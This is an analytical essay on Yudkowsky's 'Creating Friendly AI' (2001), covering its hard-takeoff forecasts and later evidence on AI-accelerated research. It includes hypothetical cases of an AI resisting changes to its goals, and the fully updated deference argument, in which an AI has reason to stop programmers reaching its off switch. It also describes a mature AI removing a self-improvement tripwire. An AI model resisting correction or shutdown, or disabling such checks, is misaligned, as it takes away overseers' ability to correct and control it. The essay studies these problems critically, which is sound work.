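# Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) and its expectation of a hard takeoff

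## The document, the institute behind it and the dates it worked to

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a book-length document by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to build an artificial intelligence that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence published it on 15 June 2001. The institute was a small American non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky expected a single program to rewrite itself from modest ability to superintelligence within weeks or hours, and he wanted its goals to be sound before that happened. He expected this rapid self-improvement to happen soon and hoped that his own institute would write the program.

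Yudkowsky was 21 at the time. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, he had been writing about the Singularity (the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence by technological means) since he was 17, and he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In a 2001 notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Yudkowsky wrote that his institute's long-term aim was to design, develop and teach the program that would become the first AI to surpass humans. It also wanted to persuade other AI projects to adopt its ideas about benevolence, but it saw its main task as building an AI itself, and *Creating Friendly AI* was preparatory work for that.

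### Seed AI, takeoff and Friendliness

Yudkowsky called that program a "seed AI". In a November 1999 mailing-list message, he said he had invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The program redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Because the AI does its own programming, improving the software also makes the programmer more intelligent, whereas in ordinary software development the programmers stay about as clever as they were.

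"Creating Friendly AI" distinguishes two speeds at which an AI might surpass people. In a slow takeoff, the AI needs months or years to become "transhuman", meaning substantially more capable than people. In a hard takeoff, it needs only weeks or hours to reach superintelligence, which is a higher level of capability, so the two scenarios differ even more than the times suggest. Yudkowsky thought the hard takeoff was "the most likely scenario", and that a designer should prepare for it regardless because it is the more demanding test.

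"Friendly AI", with a capital F, was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that acts to benefit and not harm humans, and "Friendliness" was his term for the property of being one. The definition covers any system that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however advanced. It concerns what the AI does, so an AI could qualify without a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since a self-improving program would outgrow both.

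All of this assumed that people would design an AI by hand. In his earlier strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would take a great deal of brilliant coding and architectural design, and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, is much closer to the idea he rejected. Programmers write a fairly compact training procedure and run it on enormous amounts of data and computing power. This training sets billions of numerical values, and those values, rather than the source code, hold nearly all of the system's abilities.

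### A subpaper that outgrew its parent

*Creating Friendly AI* began as a digression from *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, which Yudkowsky had announced in May 2000 as an account of how to build a seed AI. That September he took what he called "a bit of time off" from it to write a small subpaper on Friendliness, which ended up taking eight months. When he released the subpaper for comment on 18 April 2001, under the subject line *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, it ran to 740 kilobytes of text, compared with 360 for the rest of the parent work.

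That was version 0.9, which the institute circulated among academics and futurists. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June, a day after a shorter set of "Guidelines on Friendly AI". Version 1.0 is about 280 pages long, including a glossary of more than 40 pages. K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous, endorsed the document, as did the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

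For its theory of intelligence, the document relies on a companion text by Yudkowsky, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry, *Creating Friendly AI* covers the architecture of a friendly goal system, but not the machinery of intelligence or the exact content of the goals. So by mid-2001 the institute had a long treatment of how to keep a seed AI benevolent, but did not yet have a design for the seed AI that engineers could start to build.

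### Nanotechnology and the deadline

The assumptions chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* gives durations for the takeoff but no calendar years. The dates come from surrounding texts, and understanding them requires starting with a different technology.

Yudkowsky was worried about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, and in 1999 he thought it was nearly here. Laboratories could already make arbitrary DNA sequences and position single atoms with probes, and he argued that the right protein design could lead to the full technology overnight. He believed Drexler's ballpark figure was 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010". Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes the passage and uses these early forecasts as a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky's later ones.

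Yudkowsky considered deliberate misuse of nanotechnology a virtual certainty, and thought the technology powerful enough to destroy the planet. He expected civilisation to keep changing until it either created a superintelligence or wiped itself out. On this view, delay is dangerous because every year without a superintelligence is another year in which somebody might build a nanotechnological weapon. But the urgency depends heavily on his guess about when nanotechnology would arrive. Someone who accepted the rest of the argument but expected nanotechnology in 2060 would have had decades to work on AI without hurrying.

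*The Plan to Singularity*, from January 2000, set 2010 as the target for completing a self-improving AI, "with 2005 being preferable". Yudkowsky described the date as the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, not as the most likely date of completion. He allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, but wrote that one could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. This is fairly sensible planning under uncertainty, if one grants the premise about nanotechnology.

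### From deadline to forecast

A year later Yudkowsky had dropped most of his caution. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a fellow member of a mailing list, remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity seemed to have moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Yudkowsky accepted 2008, though his range still extended to 2020. He added that 2025 looked so ridiculously late that Fehlinger could rely on the Singularity having happened by then.

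He gave several reasons for the change, mainly that he no longer imagined the seed AI as the joint work of a whole civilisation's computers and programmers. He said he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers working as one machine.

Another reason was the slowness of neurons, which fire only about 200 times a second. A brain therefore has to do an enormous number of things in parallel to get anything done quickly. Yudkowsky concluded that a fast chip could do much of this parallel work one step after another, just as a spreadsheet would need massive parallelism only on a processor as slow as 200 hertz. That cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. His earlier figure was 10^17 operations per second, which would put the new one around 10^13 or 10^14.

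He also said that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI somewhat faster. He had stopped asking himself how absurd it was to imagine ever drawing a pension, and now asked when he needed to get things done to finish them before the Singularity.

None of this is strong evidence for a date seven years away, and the design was in Yudkowsky's head. Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked for a write-up of the argument about the brain, preferably with some peer review. Yudkowsky replied the next day that he was not making a career out of it. He felt obliged only to pick the best argument he could see and make his best guess from it.

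The institute made a similar forecast in 2001. Garfinkel quotes the institute as saying that its "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The quotation is second-hand, but there is little reason to doubt it, because it closely matches Yudkowsky's January message on both the favoured year and the upper limit. Yudkowsky's dates were near the early end for a circle that was already optimistic. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, written for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, reported answers ranging from the present to around 2030, with the earliest predictions of a hard takeoff falling between 2005 and 2010.

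These forecasts failed. Nanotechnology was supposed to arrive by 2010 at the latest, and it did not. Transhuman AI did not arrive in the favoured years, 2008 and 2010, and by the end of the range in 2020 there was still no AI substantially more capable than people in general. Even 2025, the year Fehlinger had permission to rely on, ended without a superintelligence. The 2010 target in *The Plan to Singularity* was a deadline rather than a forecast. The institute missed it, but the danger it was meant to forestall had not appeared by then either.

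Yudkowsky had moved his estimate from 2025 to 2008, largely because of a design he had not written down and a trend in nanotechnology that did not continue. If a superintelligence ever arrives, 2025 will have been the closer guess.

### Flare and the search for programmers

The plan for doing the work changed along with the dates. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had originally argued that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He proposed an open-source AI architecture that would first make money as a programming aid, such as an intelligent debugger. The profits would attract companies, which would improve the architecture, and the resulting industry would do most of the work toward a seed AI.

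Within months of the institute's founding he marked much of this as obsolete. In a note at the head of the document, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to do the job with fewer resources, and he kept the industry plan as a fallback. That understanding came from his own theoretical work, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and nobody had yet built anything that would test it.

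In the same January 2001 exchange, Yudkowsky listed the next steps. The institute would get tax-exempt status, which it had by April, and he would bring the design down to a level where "highly intelligent engineers" could start work on it. The institute would then raise money and find and hire the engineers.

The Singularity Institute's most concrete next project was a programming language called Flare. Yudkowsky announced its formal launch on 24 July 2001, with Dmitriy Myshkin as project leader. On its project page (2001), the institute called Flare the first "annotative" language. A Flare program, its data and ideally its running state would all be represented in XML, a text format made of labelled, nested elements, so that a programmer or another program could attach notes to any part without breaking the rest.

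The Flare language had to make self-modification easy for a young seed AI, which would not be clever enough to make sense of raw machine code. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how the AI might read the notes on a function to learn what it does, then change the code directly. If the change breaks a declared rule, such as a ban on side effects, the system raises an error. Otherwise, the AI runs the new version against a test stored alongside the code. This is a small, mechanical version of the self-improvement loop, and about the closest the institute's plans came to showing one in operation.

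The same text claims that Flare would solve problems no other language could realistically solve, and that people who merely learned to read it would think about programming differently. But it also says that at least nine-tenths of self-improving AI is cognitive science and has little to do with programming languages.

The project aimed to write its first line of code in late August 2001. Its own page already said that the AI work would probably have to begin in Python, an existing language. The project was not a success, and Timelines records its official cancellation in 2003.

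The engineers were no easier to find. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality. By 2005, in a recruiting text that Garfinkel quotes, he thought a newer and deeper theory might let the project manage with fewer people, though "those few people will have to be brilliant". The project produced no seed AI. In 2007 the institute added building a research community to its stated purpose, and in 2013 it turned its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

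## How the takeoff was supposed to happen, and how AI has advanced instead

The institute never built a seed AI, so the takeoff has not been tested as Yudkowsky described it. He expected one team to build a single AI designed to improve itself. Once that AI had enough computing power and was good enough at rewriting its own code, each improvement would quickly lead to more, and it would become superintelligent. It would then find the fastest route to advanced technology that existing laboratories and materials allowed, and acquire nanotechnology. Yudkowsky concluded that the first self-modifying AI to surpass people would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

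### A cautious assumption that was also a forecast

Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted AI designers to think like the engineer, and set out the difference in a table, paraphrased below.

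| Question | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with help from people or real-world experience | Rapidly and under its own direction |
| What does a takeoff require? | Nearly human-level intelligence | Only a system that can modify itself |
| How long does it take? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| How much does the AI's mind change? | A little | Drastically |
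| What power does the AI have? | It needs people's cooperation to survive | It has its own nanotechnology |
| Can people recover from a mistake? | Yes, someone can pull the plug | No, the first version has to be right |

Yudkowsky defended the right-hand column as a stress test. On strict arithmetic, he wrote, a 0.1% chance of a transhuman AI should count for as much as the certainty of an AI that merely runs a city's traffic. But he also thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. He expected a single AI, too, which was not the cautious choice by his own standards. In a second table, he treats a lone AI as the easier case for a designer, and a population of diverse AIs, any one of which might do severe damage, as the harder one. So it is fair to judge the takeoff as a forecast.

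### Eurisko and the threshold

Yudkowsky's example of a program that might have taken off was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for promising ideas. It stored these rules in the same form as its other concepts, so a rule for improving designs could also improve a rule. Lenat had it design fleets for a science-fiction war game, and they won the American championship in 1981 and 1982. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, because he had gone through its results each morning and thrown out the bad ones.

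Eurisko did not take off. One of its rules earned a very high score by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other rules' successes. Lenat came to think that the obstacle was a lack of common-sense knowledge, and spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

Even so, Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken "a real (albeit tiny) risk" by switching Eurisko on. He compared it to the worry, during the development of the atomic bomb, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists took that worry seriously enough to write a paper on it, whereas as far as he knew nobody had considered Eurisko a risk. His complaint about carelessness is reasonable, but the comparison makes the theory of takeoff seem better grounded than it was. The physicists could calculate how fast a burning atmosphere would lose energy, but there was no equation, and still is none,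 for how capable a program must be before its self-improvement becomes self-sustaining.

Yudkowsky thought the threshold depended on how much computing power the system had and how well it could rewrite its own source code. He concluded that if AI took longer to develop, a takeoff would begin earlier in the AI's development and go faster, because hardware would have improved in the meantime. With plenty of computing power to make up for clumsy code, a program could reach the threshold while still fairly unintelligent. As it improved that code, it would have far more computing power to exploit than it had needed to get started. He thought a machine making full use of 2 GHz chips could conceivably get "a very, very long way in an hour".

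AI arrived later than Yudkowsky expected and used far more hardware than he had in mind. By his argument, the takeoff should have started at a low level of intelligence. But in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These models have not started a takeoff, which counts heavily against his account of the threshold for one, at least for deep learning.

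Yudkowsky's best defence is that skill at rewriting source code hardly applies to neural networks. Their abilities are stored in numerical weights that nobody can read like a program, so an AI that programs very well may still be bad at editing itself. This opacity has slowed the takeoff. Yudkowsky had listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the easier assumptions for a designer, because such an AI could not fully rewrite its own goals.

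### Protein folding and nanotechnology

The last step of the sequence depends on a claim about proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a stretch of DNA specifies the order of the amino acids. In 2001 anybody could already order custom DNA from one laboratory and have another make the protein from it. Yudkowsky argued that being able to "crack the protein folding problem" would therefore be enough for nanotechnology, and that the only delay would be the laboratories' turnaround time.

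DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction half of this problem in 2020. It could often predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence about as accurately as an experiment could measure it. By 2022, DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's sense did not follow, even though the laboratories his scenario relied on were cheaper and faster than in 2001.

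Structure prediction works out a protein's shape from its sequence, but an engineer has to start with a job, find a shape that would do it, and then find a sequence that folds into that shape. The prediction also does not show how the protein will move, how tightly it will bind another molecule, how fast it will drive a reaction, or whether a cell can make it in useful amounts. A general-purpose molecular factory would also need many such parts to work together.

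Protein design has since made a good start on the reverse problem. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, a system that generates shapes for new proteins, and other networks propose sequences that should fold into those shapes. Researchers have used these tools to make proteins that bind to chosen targets, and enzymes that do not exist in nature. The tools are useful for molecular engineering, but researchers still have to make and test the candidates, many of which fail. None of the proteins designed so far can build arbitrary objects atom by atom.

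Taken literally, then, the claim was wrong. A defender could say that Yudkowsky meant a superintelligence that worked out folding by thought alone, while AlphaFold is a narrow system that learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over decades. That is fair, but on this reading the claim depends on a much broader ability, and cracking protein folding is only a sign that the AI has it. He also thought a transhuman intelligence would be enormously powerful without any new material technology, and AlphaFold is not evidence for or against that.

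### Hanson, Christiano and the shape of the curve

The economist Robin Hanson debated the takeoff with Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. They agreed that machines could eventually outdo people and that growth might speed up enormously, but disagreed about whether one small team could get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson thought that intelligence consists mostly of a lot of accumulated content and many modest tools, which no team could produce alone. He admired the Cyc project for betting on content. He expected teams to copy and trade useful ideas, so that the field would advance more or less together, as the world economy had after farming and then industry arrived. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about the design of minds to matter far more. He noted that human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same parts, yet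 chimpanzees have nothing close to a space programme.

He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more, the total number of improvements, counting the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below one. At 0.9 the total is ten and at 0.99 it is a hundred, but at one or above it grows without limit. Enrico Fermi's first reactor ran at a *k* of about 1.0006. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or improve explosively, because it would improve steadily only if returns diminished at just the right rate.

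The sum is correct, but it leaves out time, and *k* can change. If the easiest improvements come first, *k* falls as the AI advances. If people and new hardware keep adding improvements from outside, progress can continue for a long time with *k* below one. Much of Hanson's disagreement was about these outside contributions.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. He argued that people will probably build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before they build one that is excellent at it, because many people are trying and even a mediocre one would be valuable. His slow takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

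Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that human evolution had shown no such smooth build-up of economic value, and that regulation and slow institutions could keep AI from transforming the economy until very late. In the same exchange, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, although rapid progress on a test is not necessarily abrupt.

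### The loop runs through whole companies

The central idea of recursive self-improvement, that AI can speed up the creation of better AI, has held up well. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

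These estimates are uncertain. METR's main benchmark measure gives 1.9 times the old rate, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other analyses of the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the finding. Still, not everyone had predicted this finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

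OpenAI reported a similar pattern in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), where it estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate for four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

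People are still involved in this loop. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet do major work on the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers did see "signs of life".

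In Yudkowsky's plan, a seed AI would improve by rewriting itself. Today's agents instead write code and run experiments that help a company train a successor, so the model doing the work usually doesn't get smarter from it.

AI's effect on researchers' productivity must be larger than its effect on the models' progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much larger from METR's estimate. Overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that this matters about as much as labour, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, and speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine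 times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times the labour.

That conclusion extrapolates far from one uncertain estimate. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, based on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merged each day, and some colleagues at METR disputed even that. In a spring survey by METR (2026), the median gain people reported in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. Both estimates predate the November assessment, and the survey measured something different from Cotra's tenfold figure.

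### Insight or computing power

Yudkowsky's emphasis on ideas looks more justified than it did a few years ago, when progress seemed to come mainly from building larger models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had generally estimated.

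But a training run of 10^26 operations would still take about 300,000 years at 10^13 operations per second, or 30,000 years at 10^14, Yudkowsky's 2001 estimates of the speed needed for a human-level mind. Those estimates were for running a mind, and training one takes much more computing, but he had expected his cluster of ordinary computers to do both. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas.

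This makes it hard to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power used for experiments also matters. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so tripling progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if experiment compute stays fixed, but only three times the labour if experiment compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

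The objection is good, but AI may be the reason for some of that extra compute, since experiments are worth more to a company whose agents can run more of them. No one has settled how much of the progress comes from ideas and how much from hardware, and the question may not have a clear answer.

Hanson's emphasis on content has also held up well. Today's models first learn from an immense amount of human writing, which is much closer to accumulated content than to a compact theory of mind. But he was wrong to admire Cyc's method of entering knowledge by hand, since models picked up this content automatically in training.

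### One project or many

The forecast has been most plainly wrong in expecting a lone project. Several companies have advanced side by side, and insights have spread between them. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one, with its weights and an account of the method.

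However, AI development involves far fewer organisations than Hanson's picture of an economy advancing together. Only a few can pay for the largest experiments, and they use unreleased models in their own research. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, rivals could still catch up by learning the company's methods, but the company has a strong reason to hide them. A lead that grows in secret would bring the situation closer to the one Yudkowsky expected, and nobody outside the company can measure such a lead well.

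### From years to weeks

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. That is very fast, but a hard takeoff would require far more progress in a few weeks. Kinniment and colleagues also found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate stays constant, going from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a full working year of 2,000 hours would take almost two more years.

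The evidence so far fits Christiano's account better. AI that was mediocre at research came first, and it was valuable and heavily used by companies. It also falls in the range between fizzling out and exploding, which Yudkowsky considered very narrow. Christiano's economic test is still unresolved because world output has not doubled in a four-year period.

The rate may not stay constant, however. Cotra argues that if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In early November Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in its own policy, and Cotra read METR's findings as a sign that Anthropic had already met it.

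Christiano's argument applies better to the approach to powerful AI than to the period after AI can do all of the research. People would then no longer slow the research down, but experiments would still take time. A large training run takes weeks or months, so a takeoff within hours is hard to imagine with current methods. An AI that learned to improve itself without a new training run would remove that delay, and nothing METR or the companies measured in 2026 rules out such an AI.

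## The design for Friendliness and the claim that it could be built in time

A takeoff lasting hours would leave programmers no time to repair an AI's goals, and Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to get those goals right on the first attempt. He therefore wanted an AI that would help its programmers correct their mistakes.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty of correcting an AI's goals with an imaginary conversation. A programmer tells a young AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. An AI with fixed goals refuses correction, because new goals would mean fewer copies. An AI that aims to keep the programmer satisfied with its goals offers to rewire the programmer's brain. A better version accepts the correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest. Only the last version remembers that it has been wrong about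 goals before, so it checks before acting.

### Supergoals as guesses

A supergoal is a goal that the AI values for its own sake, and all its other goals get their value from supergoals. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one. The AI judges the change by its current goals. Since its future self would then work towards only two of the three, it resists the change, even without malice or an instinct for self-preservation.

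Yudkowsky's remedy was external reference semantics. The AI treats Friendliness as something outside itself, its current supergoals as an uncertain description of that thing, and the programmers' statements as evidence about it. Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. The AI gives an act a 0.7 chance of being Friendly, and the programmer says that it is not. The AI thinks the programmer would say this with probability 0.05 if the act were Friendly and 0.9 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, its new belief is

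(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.035 / 0.305 ≈ 0.11

One sentence from the programmer is enough to turn the AI against an act. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts out 90% confident that the act is good, and an objection lowers its confidence to 0.1%. If the programmer says nothing, its confidence rises to about 95%, because these programmers speak up more often about harm than about good behaviour.

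The uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to the programmers. If asking them gives it a 90% chance of choosing correctly and guessing gives it 50%, cutting itself off from them would make it worse at achieving what it is supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky warned that calling a number a probability would not be enough. In a careless design, the number would only set the strength of a goal, and the AI would end up pursuing whichever signals adjusted that strength.

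A young AI trusts its programmers because they told it to, which Yudkowsky acknowledged is circular. If it later finds independent reason to think there is a 0.2% chance that they are deluded, it can never be more than 99.8% confident of anything on their word alone. A deliberate lie would be much worse, since it could discredit everything they had ever told it.

### Reasons, and the reasons for the design

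The programmers might be wrong or unavailable, so the AI also needs to know how they reach their judgements. Yudkowsky called the causes of moral judgements "shapers". They include principles such as moral equality, and deeper habits such as expecting a reason when somebody gets special treatment. He imagined a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI that understood this shared goal could find out which side was safer, even if its programmers belonged to the wrong faction.

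An "anchor" marks a judgement whose reasons the programmers cannot fully state. The AI treats the anchor as evidence that something in their minds produced the judgement, and tries to find out what it was by asking them or by inference. If their stated argument turns out to be wrong, the AI does not immediately drop the conclusion, because they may have had a better, unstated reason for it.

Yudkowsky hoped that this process would lead to values that people share, not to the programmers' personal opinions. He expected selfish preferences to largely cancel out across humanity, because each favours a different person, and altruistic ones to reinforce each other. Two quite different programmers might then end up with identical AIs. This is a strong claim about human morality, and he had little evidence for it. People also disagree about what altruism requires, and better reasoning might not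 resolve that disagreement.

Causal validity semantics applies the same treatment to the AI's own design. The AI regards its code and goal system as the product of a causal chain that began with the programmers' intentions. A typing error, a flipped bit in memory and a bad theory of goals are all unwanted interruptions in that chain. Someone who means to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly" corrects the typo, and the AI should likewise rebuild itself as its programmers would have built it if they had known better. It should also be able to replace causal validity semantics if the programmers came to regret it.

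The difficulty is explaining where the chain of causes gets its authority. Yudkowsky started from the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, but tracing causes back far enough leads to chemicals and the Big Bang, which have no purposes. He replied that a rule which invalidates everything also invalidates itself, and admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part". This is a fair reply to despair about morality, but it leaves open which causes the AI should count as valid, which an engineer would have to decide.

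### The Bayesian Boundary

A sufficiently intelligent AI would eventually be able to predict everything its programmers might tell it. Yudkowsky called this point the Bayesian Boundary. In the worked example above, the objection moved the AI's belief from 0.7 to 0.11 because the AI had not known what the programmer would say. Past the Boundary, the AI would already have taken the objection into account, so hearing it would not change the AI's belief.

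This is the basis of a later objection to making AI safe through uncertainty about its goals. Yudkowsky himself raised this objection in the 2010s, calling it the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the programmers know which outcome the plan would have and can veto it, letting them decide is worth 6 on average, because they block the bad cases. The AI therefore has a good reason to leave its off switch alone.

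Now suppose the AI has learned everything the programmers could teach it and still puts the chance at 0.6. It no longer expects to choose better by letting them decide. Going ahead is still worth 2, while being switched off is worth nothing, so the AI has a reason to stop them from reaching the switch, despite its uncertainty.

Yudkowsky's partial answer in 2001 was that, past the Boundary, what matters is whether the forces that act on the programmers also act on the AI. If the programmers would have given an instruction for valid reasons, the AI should follow it without waiting to hear it. External reference semantics alone could not achieve this, because it only lets the programmers' words change the content of the AI's goals. The AI would also need shapers to work out which reasons were valid, and causal validity semantics to see that its own structure might be wrong.

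This explains why an AI might act on words that contain no new information, but not what happens if its idea of a valid reason is mistaken. It would foresee the programmers' objection, judge it to be confused and carry on. Causal validity semantics is supposed to make the AI doubt that judgement, but it would have to use the same judgement to decide whether the doubt was justified. This criticism of the design therefore holds unless the programmers correctly build the machinery for correcting mistakes before the AI reaches the Boundary.

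### The improvements counter

To give the programmers time for this, Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI slows its self-improvement while they catch up. Even a primitive self-improving program could have a simple version. It would count its improvements, such as a new rule of thumb or a better parameter, and check the total after each one, since the program could change a lot within an hour.

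In Yudkowsky's example, the program makes 1,000 improvements on a normal day. The table shows when it would reach each threshold if, for illustration, that rate doubled every hour and no safeguard stopped the growth.

| Improvements | Response | Time from start |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | The program alerts the programmers | 7.4 hours |
| 50,000 | It stops improving itself and calls them | 9.7 hours |
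| 51,000 | It goes into stasis | Under two minutes later |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down | About five seconds later |

The programmers would have a little over two hours between the alert and the first stop, which is enough time to wake up and drive to work but not to solve an open problem in moral philosophy. The automatic stop would give them more time.

A more mature AI might notice the counter and remove it, so Yudkowsky wanted such an AI to understand why it should stop. Self-improvement normally increases future Friendliness, but could reduce it without outside guidance. In his example, further growth has a value of +1,000 before the first stop, −100 after it and −10,000 after the second.

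Yudkowsky called the simple counter a makeshift. He said its main weaknesses were that it would miss both a few improvements of very high quality and an AI that became generally intelligent within the first 50,000 improvements. But it required little effort and no breakthrough, which makes it one of the most practical ideas in the document. Today's companies would struggle to copy it directly because their progress comes from many people, agents and training runs, with no obvious unit to count.

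### Ten projects, but not a hundred

Yudkowsky expected even a rushed project to need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours for Friendliness as for the rest of the AI. A careful team would then lose little speed to a careless one, and differences in funding or talent would matter more. Nobody has tested this estimate by building his design. Current spending doesn't confirm it either, although AI companies spend far less on alignment than on capabilities, because he was estimating how much work would be enough and their alignment work is unfinished.

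Yudkowsky was less optimistic about computing power. More computing power makes AI easier to build, because trial and error can replace some of the understanding, but it does not provide a theory of Friendliness. In the extreme case of a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain, he thought evolving an AI might work at least as well as designing one. Programmers would make random changes to a population of programs, test them and keep the best ones.

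Evolving programs against a test preserves only the traits that the test rewards. If the test is chess, Yudkowsky argued, whatever goals the programs started with will collapse into winning at chess. They might evolve an instinct to protect pawns but none to protect their own memory, because nothing in the test threatens it. Making such a system Friendly would take most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped this work would finish first. Humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, he wrote, "but not a hundred".

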